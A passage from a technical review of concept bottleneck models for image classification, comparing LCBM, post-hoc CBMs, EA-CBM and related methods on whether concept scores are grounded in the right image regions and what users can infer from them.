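LCBM, the remedy that Jeon and colleagues propose, asks CLIP about small pieces of the photograph. On CUB, it works as follows:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 feature vectors. A linear layer computes the concept scores from their average.
2. The method cuts the photograph into 49 overlapping patches of 56 by 56 pixels, one per grid cell. CLIP scores every patch against every phrase.
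3. Each concept has one prototype, a learned vector of the same length as the features. The method computes the similarity between each prototype and each cell.
4. In each cell, only the seven concepts with the highest CLIP scores remain. The method mixes their prototypes in proportion to their similarity to the cell, averages the mixtures over all cells and predicts the species from the result. This extra task trains the prototypes to resemble the cells they stand for.
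5. A further loss makes each concept's influence map match the similarity map of its prototype.

If F(p) is the feature vector in cell p and w_k is the weight vector for concept k, the influence of the cell on the concept score is

V_k(p) = w_k · F(p) / 49

The method turns V_k and the prototype's similarity map into distributions over the 49 cells and penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If the prototype for "black wing" resembles the cells over the wing, the concept's score should come from those cells too.

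Scoring patches separately helps because CLIP cannot use the breast to score a patch that shows only the wing. But each patch has to be large enough for CLIP to recognize what it shows. When the researchers reduced the patches to 32 by 32 pixels, the highlighted area covered 44 percent of the marked box, down from 51 percent.

The last loss controls where a score comes from but not how high it is. Adding the same amount to V_k in every cell raises the concept score but leaves the distribution over cells unchanged. LCBM has no loss that compares the score with a concept label, so whether a concept is scored as present depends largely on what helps to predict the class. As with joint training, this favors scores that carry information about the class.

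LCBM's maps contain the marked point more often than those of the other two models on every dataset except skin diseases. Part of this gain may come from highlighting larger areas. On the animals, LCBM's area covers 70 percent of the marked box, compared with 41 percent for LF-CBM, but its overlap score is only 2 points higher. These figures imply that LCBM highlights an area about twice the size of the box, while LF-CBM's is about the size of the box. The improvement on cars is more convincing, because the overlap rises from 18 to 30 percent.

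The Grad-CAM test also favors LCBM because, for a linear layer on averaged features, Grad-CAM displays the positive part of V_k, which LCBM's loss shapes. The deletion test does not have this problem, and in it LCBM's scores fall further than those of the other models on all four datasets. They keep 79 percent of their value on CUB, 88 percent on the animals, 82 percent on the cars and 66 percent on skin diseases.

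These percentages depend on the starting scores, because the sigmoid compresses changes in scores close to 1. On the animals, the reported figures imply average starting scores of about 0.98 for VLG-CBM, 0.92 for LF-CBM and 0.85 for LCBM. Converting the scores back to their values before the sigmoid gives a drop of about 0.6 for all three models. On CUB, the same conversion gives a drop of 1.0 for LCBM and 0.7 for the other two. The conversion is rough because it treats averages as single scores, but it suggests that LCBM's advantage is real on birds and doubtful on the animals.

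No experiment shows how much of the gain comes from the prototypes and the matching loss. Jeon and colleagues trained LCBM's whole network, while the other models used a frozen one that had already learned to recognize the classes. LCBM also inherits CLIP's biases, as they acknowledge.

### Reading concepts from a frozen network

A post-hoc CBM starts from an already trained network, which turns an image into a vector of activations f(x). Each concept score measures how far this vector points in a certain direction v_k:

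g_k(x) = v_k · f(x)

One can find the direction for "striped" by fitting a linear classifier that separates the activations of images with stripes from those of images without. The images often come from a separate dataset such as Broden, which has labels for many objects, materials and textures. If the network is CLIP, the text vector for "striped" can serve as the direction, without any example images. LF-CBM and VLG-CBM also learn a linear layer on a frozen network, so *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) treats them as post-hoc CBMs too.

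They call a concept predictor faithful if it minimizes the expected error against the true concept labels on the images people will use it for. This is a weaker requirement than grounding, because a predictor that inferred every concept from a reliable proxy cue would meet it.

Their main test uses synthetic images of a single object, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes. They measured class accuracy twice, once with a label predictor trained on the model's own scores and once with a fixed rule that gives the correct class when given the true concepts.

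| Concept supervision | Concept accuracy (%) | Class accuracy, trained predictor (%) | Class accuracy, fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| True labels, images of a very different kind | 77 | 100 | 21 |
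| True labels with 25 percent random noise | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP scores (LF-CBM) | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 scores (LF-CBM) | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO labels (VLG-CBM) | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained label predictor is nearly perfect in every row, even when the concept scores are badly wrong, because it learns what each score tracks regardless of the score's name. With the fixed rule, VLG-CBM is barely better than a random guess, which would be right 3 percent of the time. Its concept accuracy of 85 percent overstates how well it detects concepts, because most concepts are absent from any single object and marking them absent counts as correct. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the detector often missed the concepts, and they attribute this to the plain shapes on white backgrounds, which differ greatly from the photographs it learned from. The result for VLG-CBM is therefore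 weak evidence of how it performs on photographs.

The comparison with random noise is more general. Write c_k for the true label, c̃_k for the label supplied by the vision-language model, and f_i for one of the network's activations. A linear concept predictor trained on the supplied labels is also optimal for the true ones if

E[(c̃_k(x) − c_k(x)) f_i(x)] = 0 for every i

The labeling errors must not correlate with anything the network represents. If a vision-language model labels a boat in every image that contains water, its errors correlate with the activations for water, and the concept predictor learns to use water as evidence for boats.

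Random flips do not quite satisfy this condition. If we flip a quarter of the labels, the average label becomes 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it, so the errors still depend on the concept. But the flips pull the scores toward 0.5 without moving them across it, which explains the 98 percent in the table.

The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated with the network's activations, both on the synthetic images and for the 50 CUB concepts examined. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation on the synthetic images, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Yet it produced the worst result with the fixed rule, so the correlation alone does not reliably indicate which model gives the best labels.

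When the concept examples come from a separate dataset, the danger is that they look different from the images in the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate this difference by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If its error rate is ε, their measure is

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. The measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy on the synthetic images, and above 0.85 for concepts transferred between Broden and CUB. Developers can therefore use it as a warning sign when they have no concept labels for their own images.

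### Concepts with meaningless names

Class accuracy can stay high even when the concepts are meaningless. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the learned directions v_k with random ones and trained only the label predictor. With the same number of concepts, the learned directions gave only slightly higher class accuracy than the random ones. Enough random directions preserve most of the information in the activations, so the label predictor can still recover what is relevant to the class.

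Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show the same problem in models like LF-CBM. If W_c is the matrix of the concept layer and W_f that of the label predictor, the class scores are

W_f (W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c) f(x)

Together, the two layers form a single linear classifier on the image features. On 100 ImageNet classes, such a CBM was more than 85 percent accurate when its concepts were random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from Roman law. An ordinary linear classifier on the same features reached 91 percent. The equation alone does not make the concepts irrelevant, because a short list of them would still limit what W_f W_c can express. The random list, however, had 2,500 entries, too many to impose much of a limit.

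Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step to the concept layer. With this step, irrelevant concepts lower ImageNet accuracy by about 25 points, so the predicted class depends more on the choice of concepts. The step does not make a concept score depend on the named part, because the concept layer still learns to match a similarity score for the whole image. Their accuracy comparisons do not measure where in the image the evidence for a concept lies.

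### Comparison with human labels

Yan and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of supervision by testing label-free, post-hoc and human-supervised CBMs on the same images, all with the image network of CLIP ViT-L/14. The post-hoc CBM in the table learned its directions from labeled examples. The last two columns give mean average precision (mAP).

| Dataset | CTS, LF-CBM | CTS, VLG-CBM | CTS, post-hoc CBM | CTS, sequential CBM | mAP, LF-CBM | mAP, sequential CBM |
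|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 34.3 | 22.4 | 36.5 | 56.2 | 18.2 | 28.2 |
| FunnyBirds | 66.5 | 61.8 | 75.6 | 88.2 | 22.9 | 66.6 |
| MonuMAI | 63.8 | 44.7 | 60.3 | 64.5 | 21.3 | 56.9 |
| PACO-LVIS | 55.5 | 30.3 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 10.7 | 57.9 |
| Pascal-Part | 57.6 | 56.5 | 51.7 | 55.7 | 41.5 | 84.0 |
| CelebA | 91.3 | 17.5 | 79.4 | 85.9 | 40.0 | 69.9 |

LF-CBM locates concepts much worse than the sequential CBM on both bird datasets and about equally well or slightly better on the other four, so supervision from CLIP has no consistent advantage. VLG-CBM has the lowest CTS of the four models on every dataset except Pascal-Part, which fits what Jeon and colleagues found. However, Yan and colleagues count a concept that a model leaves out as a miss, so missing concepts may account for some of VLG-CBM's low scores.

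LF-CBM's mAP is far lower than the sequential CBM's on all six datasets, even where its CTS is higher. This can happen because CTS uses only images that contain the concept. In CelebA's portraits, for example, a map for "wearing lipstick" could peak on the lips every time even if the concept score barely separates faces with lipstick from faces without it.

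## How far does training on marked image regions fix the problem?

Concept labels usually do not record where in the photograph the concept appears, whether they come from people or from a vision-language model. Region labels do, using an outline, a box or a point to mark the part that shows the concept.

### Penalties on irrelevant pixels

Researchers first used such marks to train ordinary classifiers. In the method of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, a person marks the pixels that should not affect the prediction. If A_i is 1 for a marked pixel value and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_k is the predicted probability of class k, training adds the penalty

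λ Σ_i (A_i · ∂/∂x_i Σ_k log ŷ_k)²

One method adds a training penalty that is large when a slight change to a marked pixel would change the prediction. One test of this method used handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. The square's shade gave away the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got only 55 percent of the test images right. Training with the penalty on the squares raised accuracy to about 96 percent, the level the network reached on digits without squares.

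Gradients describe only very small changes, so a network can pass this check and still respond to a large change in a region marked irrelevant. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) trains the network to keep its prediction stable when the irrelevant regions are altered. This worked better than the earlier methods on four datasets, and adding a light gradient penalty worked best. The paper also warns that marking irrelevant regions image by image is laborious.

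These methods all act on the class prediction. A CBM needs image regions marked separately for each concept, because the breast is irrelevant to "black wing" but essential to "yellow breast".

### How EA-CBM works

The Evidence-Aligned CBM (EA-CBM) of Yan and colleagues applies region labels directly to the concept scores. Its image network, a vision transformer from CLIP, turns a photograph into a grid of 16 by 16 feature vectors. Each concept has a filter, which is a learned vector w_c with a bias b_c. If F(p) is the feature vector in cell p, the evidence for concept c in that cell and the concept score are

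e_c(p) = w_c · F(p) + b_c

z_c = (1/256) Σ_p e_c(p)

The values e_c(p) form an evidence map, and the score is the map's average. A linear label predictor then computes the class from the scores.

Training combines the usual concept and class losses with three region losses. Each round uses one concept per photograph, chosen from those that are present and have a marked region, such as the wing for "black wing".

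**Region-filter matching** links the appearance of the region to the right concept. Let r be the average feature vector inside the marked region. The loss is

L_match = −log [ exp(cos(r, w_c)/τ) / Σ_d exp(cos(r, w_d)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all concepts with a label for this photograph, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when the wing's features resemble the "black wing" filter more than any other concept's filter. If the wing is also striped, the same features should match "striped wing" best too, so the two filters can at most tie.

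**Spatial grounding** shapes the evidence map. Write softplus(u) for ln(1 + eᵘ), a smooth function that is near zero for very negative u and grows steadily for positive u. With ẽ_c(p) for the evidence without its bias and τ′ for another constant,

L_grnd = ½ [ mean of softplus(−ẽ_c(p)/τ′) inside the region + mean of softplus(ẽ_c(p)/τ′) outside it ]

The loss rewards positive evidence on the wing and penalizes it elsewhere. Because it averages the two areas separately, a small part counts as much as the large area around it.

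**Matched perturbation** compares hiding the wing with hiding a control region of the same bird. Let d_t be the drop in z_c when the target region is hidden and d_c the drop for the control. Then

L_pert = softplus(0.25 − (d_t − d_c)) + ½ softplus(0.25 − d_t) + ½ ψ(d_c)

where ψ(d) is d²/2 for changes smaller than 1 and |d| − ½ for larger ones. The first term asks for a larger drop under the target mask than under the control mask. The second asks for a drop under the target mask itself, and the third keeps the score stable under the control mask. In training, the loss averages over up to four controls.

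Suppose the target is the wing and the control is the breast. The table shows the loss for four imaginary predictors of "black wing".

| Predictor | Drop, wing hidden | Drop, breast hidden | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the wing | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Hardly reacts to either mask | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.21 |
| Reacts equally to both masks | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| Relies on the breast | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.71 |

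For the predictor in the top row, the three terms are 0.275, 0.126 and 0.0025. The loss is highest for the predictor that uses the breast. The ordinary concept loss would not penalize that predictor as long as its answers were right.

After training, the model needs only the photograph, without any marks.

### Where the evidence maps peak

Yan and colleagues compared EA-CBM with twelve other CBMs on six datasets. The table shows the concept trustworthiness score (CTS), which counts how often a saliency map peaks close to the named part. The last two columns come from single training runs.

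| Dataset | Best other CBM | EA-CBM | EA-CBM without region losses | EA-CBM, regions marked on 5% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 56.2 | 98.4 | 17.8 | 81.7 |
| Pascal-Part | 59.5 | 89.7 | 35.6 | 86.1 |
| PACO-LVIS | 56.0 | 83.2 | 39.9 | 69.2 |
| MonuMAI | 64.5 | 91.0 | 49.2 | 78.1 |
| FunnyBirds | 88.2 | 99.4 | 33.2 | 97.8 |
| CelebA | 91.3 | 99.9 | 64.8 | 99.8 |

EA-CBM leads on every dataset, by 8.6 to 42.2 points. This mostly shows the value of region labels rather than EA-CBM's design, since only one of the other models, the prototype-grounded one, was also trained on marked regions.

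Comparing EA-CBM with and without its region losses is more informative. On CUB, removing them lowers CTS by about 80 points but slightly raises species accuracy, from 85.9 to 86.2 percent, and barely changes mean average precision (mAP) for concepts. A developer who looked only at the usual accuracy measures would therefore have no reason to prefer the version whose maps highlight the right part.

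The 80 points still overstate the gain, because EA-CBM without region losses has a lower CTS on CUB than any of the other twelve models. The region losses partly correct a weakness in EA-CBM's own design. One possible reason is that EA-CBM takes its maps from the output of the transformer's last block, where the patches have exchanged information once more than in the layer that most of the other models use.

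CTS also favors EA-CBM because the grounding loss directly shapes the model's evidence map, and its Grad-CAM map is the positive part of that map without the bias.

The score is also lenient because near misses can count as hits. Yan and colleagues therefore describe CTS as an upper bound on how often the peak lies inside the region. A bird's eye, crown and throat can all fit within one 90-by-90-pixel window. But leniency alone doesn't explain EA-CBM's lead, which is large even for small regions. For parts that cover less than 1 percent of the image, EA-CBM scored 83.8 percent, compared with 38.8 to 52.1 percent for three of the other models.

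Even when a map peaks in the right place, most of the score can still come from elsewhere. Suppose the wing covers 20 of the 256 cells, with evidence of 5 in each, and every other cell has evidence of 1. The peak is on the wing, but the wing contributes 100 to the total and the other cells contribute 236, or 70 percent of it. The grounding loss discourages such maps, but CTS would not detect them.

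### Location without dependence

Yan and colleagues also ran their removal test with matched controls for every combination of region losses. The removal columns show the percentage of cases in which hiding the named part lowered the concept score more than hiding a similar area did. Chance is about 50 percent.

| Region losses | CUB: CTS | CUB: removal test (%) | Pascal-Part: CTS | Pascal-Part: removal test (%) |
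|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 66.3 | 35.6 | 78.2 |
| Matching | 96.5 | 67.4 | 88.4 | 78.9 |
| Grounding | 86.5 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2 | 66.6 | 89.4 | 79.7 |
| Perturbation | 23.5 | 95.2 | 38.5 | 93.8 |
| All three | 98.4 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 94.2 |

On CUB, the two location losses raise CTS from 17.8 to 98.2, and the model's maps then point to the right part nearly every time. But the removal test result barely changes, which means the model's scores depend on that part only about as often as before. The perturbation loss alone raises the removal test result to 95.2 percent, but fewer than a quarter of the maps peak near the part.

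Both results are possible because a transformer mixes information between patches. A filter's evidence for "black wing" can come from the cells over the wing without depending on the wing itself, and cells elsewhere can contain information about the wing. A developer who wants an accurate map and a score that depends on the part therefore has to train and test for both.

Each combination was trained only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. The large differences are more reliable, since the full model's CTS had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points across three runs.

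The removal test is not fully independent of the training either, because both hide the same kinds of region. A network could learn to lower its wing scores whenever it detects an artificial patch over the wing. This is less likely because the test fills the hidden area with a uniform average color, which training does not, but it is still possible.

A predictor can also learn to depend on the part without region losses. On FunnyBirds, the version trained without them passed the removal test 92.9 percent of the time. The training images include birds with missing parts, and the labels mark the corresponding concepts as absent. A predictor that ignored the part would get those images wrong, which may explain the result. The parts are also computer-drawn and easy to recognize, which may have contributed.

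### How many images need marks?

EA-CBM avoids the expense of marking every training image. With regions marked on only 5 percent of the training images, its CTS exceeds that of the best other CBM on all six datasets. On CUB, this means 200 photographs, an average of one per species. Yan and colleagues also saved work on CUB by drawing squares around the dataset's existing keypoints instead of outlining each part.

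They then also limited the concept labels to those 5 percent of images and gave the rest only a class label. CTS on CUB was 85.5, but concept mAP fell from 32.0 to 23.0. On MonuMAI, where 5 percent is 53 photographs of buildings, mAP fell from 81.5 to 47.2. A few examples can teach the network where a part is, but not how to distinguish the properties the part can have.

Yan and colleagues measured accuracy, mAP and CTS in these experiments but did not repeat the removal test, so it is unknown whether training on 200 marked photographs would also make the scores depend on the right part.

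### Assigning concepts to parts

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) builds the link between concepts and parts into the network. The model has one vector for each of 12 bird parts, and a fixed list assigns each concept to a vector. For example, "black wing" can use only the wing vector. Concepts about overall size and shape use a separate vector for the whole bird.

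To compute the vector for a part, the model averages the features of 1,024 image patches with different weights. The weight of patch n for part p is proportional to

g(n) · exp( q_p · k(n)/√d − ‖φ(n) − μ_p‖²/(2σ_p²) )

Here g(n) is the estimated probability that the patch shows the bird. The product q_p · k(n) measures how well the patch matches what the model has learned about the part, and d is the length of the vectors q_p and k(n). The last term gives more weight to patches whose position φ(n) is near the part's expected position μ_p, and σ_p controls how strongly.

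An alignment loss pulls the weighted average position of the patches toward the part's keypoint. The table shows how the results on CUB change with the number of photographs that have keypoints. Pointing accuracy is how often the patch with the largest weight lies within one patch of the keypoint.

| Photographs used for alignment | Pointing accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 86.4 |
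| 27 | 52.8 | 88.5 |
| 54 | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| 539 | 67.0 | 88.8 |
| 5,394 | 70.4 | 88.9 |

Training on 27 photographs, far fewer than the number of species, gives about three-quarters of the accuracy reached with all 5,394. Accuracy was much lower when automatically discovered parts replaced the human keypoints, reaching at most 21.4 percent. These figures cannot be compared with CTS scores because the allowed area here covers about 1 percent of the image, while the CTS window covers 16 percent.

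The fixed list guarantees only that "black wing" uses the vector named "wing", though Ramachandram calls the grounding a structural guarantee. The model without the alignment loss has the same list, and its wing vector can draw on most of the body. The patch features also come from a transformer, DINOv3, which mixes information between patches as CLIP's does. Ramachandram did not test whether hiding a part lowers the scores of that part's concepts.

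Good pointing does not prevent leakage, either. The jointly trained model had higher pointing accuracy than the sequentially trained one, 70.8 percent against 64.2, but its predicted concept probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.02 for the sequential model. Randomly corrupting half of the concepts barely affected the joint model's species accuracy but nearly destroyed the sequential model's. Ramachandram concludes that the joint model stores extra information about the species in the exact size of its scores.

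### Regions without human marks

The segment-based classifier of Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, needs no human region labels. CLIP selects the phrases that best fit the image, the detector Grounding DINO draws boxes for them, and a segmentation model, SAM, turns the boxes into outlines. VLG-CBM uses detected boxes mainly to produce labels, but here the model makes its prediction from the segments themselves. It processes each one separately and computes concept scores z_i for segment i. The score for class y is

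ℓ_y = Σ_i α_iy (w_y · z_i + b_y)

where α_iy is a learned weight for the segment, and w_y and b_y belong to the label predictor. A user can therefore see how much each segment contributed to the class.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested the model on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most training images pair waterbirds with water and landbirds with land. On its worst combination of bird and background, the model was 72.0 percent accurate, compared with 65.1 percent for the best other CBM they tested. Most non-CBM methods designed for this problem reached 86 to 93 percent, some without labels for the combinations during training, but they do not explain their predictions through concepts. Replacing the segments with the whole image while keeping the rest of the design lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, so the segments explain only part of the improvement.

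The tests of location and meaning on CUB are less encouraging. The model located annotated bird parts 56.0 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent when the same segments were ranked by CLIP's own scores. Its concepts agreed only weakly with the CUB attributes, with an mAP of 18.4 compared with 11.2 for a random ranking. With automatic segments, nobody has to mark regions, but every new image has to go through all three pretrained models, and the classifier cannot use any part they miss.

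### The right place but the wrong property

Region labels for "black wing" and "white wing" both mark the wing, so tests of location cannot show whether a predictor has recognized the color. The grounding loss in EA-CBM doesn't train the network to tell the two colors apart, because it applies only to concepts that are present. It trains the "black wing" map to be bright on black wings, but doesn't train it to be dark on white ones. The network has to learn that difference from the concept and matching losses.

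On CUB, EA-CBM seems to learn little more about such differences than other models do. Its concept mAP of 32.1 is the highest of the thirteen models, but a joint CBM reaches 31.6, and EA-CBM without region losses does just as well. A random ranking would score roughly 10. The crowdworkers' inconsistent labels limit how high any model can score, but the region losses clearly improved the maps without improving the predictions.

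A predictor could pass both the location and removal tests without recognizing color. Suppose it identifies the species, detects whether the wing is visible, and if so predicts that species' usual wing color. Its evidence map could peak on the wing, and its score would fall when the wing was hidden. But it would still predict a black wing if someone recolored a goldfinch's wing white. Yan and colleagues hide parts but do not recolor them, so their tests cannot rule out this kind of predictor.

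In some of Ramachandram's examples, the model attends to the right part but confidently predicts concepts that disagree with the labels. For a Tennessee warbler, three of the six most confident concepts were wrong according to CUB, each with a probability of at least 0.97. For a lazuli bunting, which has blue plumage, all six were blue parts and all six disagreed with the labels, but Ramachandram attributes this to how CUB records colors rather than to model error.

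Training an ordinary classifier to focus on the right object can also leave it relying on the wrong property of that object. Stammer and colleagues built scenes of simple objects in which one class always contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is gray in every training image but has a random color in the test images. When they trained a network with outlines of the relevant objects, its saliency maps moved onto those objects. Yet its test accuracy rose only from 70.3 to 70.8 percent, because the misleading color is on the cube itself. On a larger version with seven classes, the outlines raised accuracy more, from 84.5 to 89.3 percent.

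Results on medical images are less uniform. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources. Most of the sick patients came from one source in the training data and from the other in the test data. The table shows the test AUC and the overlap between the saliency map and the marked region, on a scale from 0 to 1.

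| Training method | AUC | Overlap with the marked region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Scrambling the pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Matching the features of scrambled and intact images | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Penalizing gradients outside the region (GradMask) | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The method with the highest average AUC did not improve the maps, although its results varied widely between runs. In a similar experiment on pneumonia, GradMask produced the best maps, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues point out that masks cannot remove misleading features inside the marked region. They also caution that their datasets were small and that the differences between training and test data were extreme.

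When a model relies on the wrong property, the feedback has to name that property. Stammer and colleagues gave this kind of feedback to a different type of model, which lists the shape, size, color and material of every object and then predicts the class from that list. They penalized the second step for using the color gray, and accuracy on the class with the gray cubes rose from 53 to 84 percent. This worked because the part that lists the attributes had learned them from scenes without the misleading color, so its color and shape predictions were already reliable. In a CBM, the concept predictor would have to supply the list, and its predictions may not be reliable.

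## What may a user infer from a correct concept score?

The tests so far compare models, but a user has to interpret one score for one photograph. Suppose a CBM gives "black wing" a score of 0.96 for a goldfinch, and the bird does have black wings. The user might take this score to support any of three claims:

- Presence: the bird probably has black wings.
- Detection: the model recognized the black of the wing in this photograph.
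- Use: the model's label, "American goldfinch", depended on the black wing.

### What each claim needs

Presence requires only that high scores usually go with the concept in images like this one. Concept accuracy supports this claim, but less than it seems to when the concept is rare. Suppose 5 percent of photographs show a concept, and the predictor reports it in 90 percent of those and in 3 percent of the others. Its concept accuracy is

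0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.97

but the share of its positive predictions that are correct is only

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0285) ≈ 0.61

With class-level labels, accuracy measures agreement with a list of concepts for the species. A high score for black wings then supports the claim that birds of this species usually have black wings, but the bird in the picture may not have them.

A predictor detects wing color only if its score would change with the color of the wing. Concept accuracy cannot establish that it would, because a predictor that infers the color from the breast can be just as accurate as one that uses the wing.

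The label predictor uses a concept score only if changing the score would change the label. This is easy to check in a standard CBM with a linear label predictor. If the model predicts goldfinch, and goldfinch would still have the highest total with "black wing" set to 0, the label did not depend on that score. If the label did depend on the score, it depended on the wing itself only if the detection claim also holds.

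Alshami and colleagues test how a model's labels depend on its full set of concepts. They rank the concepts by how much the output for the true class changes when they set one concept's entry to zero. They then remove concepts in that order and record label accuracy. The area under the resulting curve is small if accuracy falls sharply after a few removals. On CUB it was 0.10 for the standard CBM and 0.47 for the CEM, so the CEM's labels depend much less on any small group of concepts. The comparison is not exact, because zero means "absent" when the entry is a probability, but a vector of zeros in a CEM stands for neither "present" nor "absent".

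### Is an explanation from the wrong evidence empty?

Raman and colleagues argue that interpreting concept scores is "vacuous" when the predictors rely on spurious features. In one of their examples, a predictor for "red fruit" responds to a fruit bowl. If the model labels a picture "apple" and its explanation lists "red fruit", the user will expect a different result for a green apple. But changing the apple's color might not change the score, while removing the bowl would.

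This argument is convincing about detection and use, but it goes too far about presence. If most fruit bowls in the data contain red fruit, a high score for red fruit is still evidence that red fruit is present, even if the predictor responded to the bowl.

A concept score of 0.97 for a tail color does not show whether the tail is visible or its color is assumed. A model could avoid this problem by having a separate output for whether the part is visible. Birdwatchers also infer the color of parts they cannot see, but they can say that they are assuming it, and will change their minds if the part comes into view and has a different color. The substitution tests on SUB suggest that many CBMs keep predicting the usual attribute even when a different one is visible.

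Correlated cues can make concept predictions more accurate. If the wing is blurry, combining it with the breast gives a better estimate of the wing's color than the wing alone. But users may then count the same evidence twice. Suppose a yellow breast makes "goldfinch" four times as likely relative to the alternatives, and a black wing independently makes it five times as likely. Starting from even odds, a user who trusts both scores arrives at odds of 20 to 1, or 95 percent. If the model inferred the wing's color from the breast alone, the second score adds no evidence, and the odds should be 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

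Whether the inference does harm depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a CBM infers tail color from the body and gives every crow a high score for "black tail". Someone searching a photo collection for birds with black tails can rely on these scores, because almost all crows have black tails, including those whose tails are out of view. A biologist using the same model to find crows with white tail feathers, an abnormality that affects 100 of the 10,000 crows in the collection, cannot. The model predicts a black tail for all 10,000, so it finds none of the 100 birds even though its accuracy for this concept is 99 percent.

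### Does useful leakage justify the wrong evidence?

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage on the grounds that most concept lists are incomplete. A list is complete if, once the concepts C are known, the image X reveals nothing more about the label Y:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

If a list of animal concepts leaves out "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will have trouble recognizing reptiles. To be accurate, it must get the missing information some other way.

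Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Split the representation Ĉ_i of each concept into a part C̄_i that an intervention overwrites and a remainder R_i, and write R for all the remainders together. The conditions are

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

where −i stands for all concepts except i. Sufficiency means that the remainders contain whatever the concepts leave out about the label. Localization means that whatever concept i adds about the label is in the part that a user can overwrite. To encourage both, training includes the label loss that results when true values replace all the predicted concepts.

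Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. A hybrid CBM, which has 500 unnamed activations alongside its concept scores, identified the species correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for an independent CBM. Concept AUC was about 94 percent in both. For each species, the five largest weights in the two label predictors had 4.3 entries in common on average, nearly as many as two independent CBMs share (4.5). Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

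These results show that a model can use extra information and still use its named concepts much as an ordinary CBM does, but they do not justify taking a concept score from the wrong part of the image. Both conditions concern information about the label, and neither restricts where in the image a score comes from. A hybrid model could base "black tail" only on the tail and represent everything else in its unnamed activations. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside spurious cues and changes in the data as legitimate concerns, but ones that affect neural networks in general. These are the main dangers of inferring a tail from a body.

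Leakage also weakens claims about how a model uses its concept scores. The hybrid model has a 26-percentage-point advantage because it uses information that the 22 scores do not provide, so those scores only partly explain its labels. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees but argues that a model without leakage would explain no more and be less accurate. That is a good reason to prefer the hybrid, as long as its developers tell users how much the concepts leave out.

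Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage is benign, but want to know where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. They describe CUB as incomplete, while Espinosa Zarlenga describes its 112 concepts as complete. Both can be right, because the class-level labels identify every species, but the crowdworkers' labels for individual photographs do not. The class-level labels make the concepts complete by including attributes that a photograph may not show, which a model can only infer.

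### What happens when a user corrects a score?

If a label predictor has learned to treat "curved beak" as evidence of species, as Saralajew and colleagues warn, a true correction can produce a wrong label. Suppose thrashers and wrens both have curved beaks, but the concept predictor relies on the species as a whole and recognizes thrashers more easily. It typically gives "curved beak" 0.98 for thrashers and 0.80 for wrens. From these scores s, the label predictor might learn that the log-odds of "thrasher" over "wren" are

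20 × (s − 0.88)

For a wren with a curved-beak score of 0.80, the label predictor gives "thrasher" a probability of 17 percent. If a user sees that the beak is curved and changes the score to 1, the probability rises to 92 percent. The user is right about the beak, but the label predictor treats a score of 1 as strong evidence of a thrasher.

Independent training or rounding the scores would prevent this error, but neither helps much if the model mistakes one species for another and outputs the wrong list of concepts. Two unrelated lists differ on roughly a third of the 112 concepts, so correcting one concept leaves most of the evidence in favor of the wrong species.

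Saralajew and colleagues tested the precondition that concept scores respond to the evidence a person would inspect, and found that they often do not. They did not test interventions. Margeloiu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They measured how important each concept was to the label predictors of CBMs trained on CUB, and compared this with its importance to a label predictor trained on true concepts. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for the sequential CBM and 0.24 for the joint one. We would expect this if the label predictors had learned other meanings for the scores, but importance can also shift between strongly correlated concepts without any change in meaning.

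*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting several concepts can even increase a CBM's error. The paper attributes this to irrelevant information in the concept representations. On AwA2, an animal dataset, all the models retained little of this information, and corrections worked about equally well for all of them.

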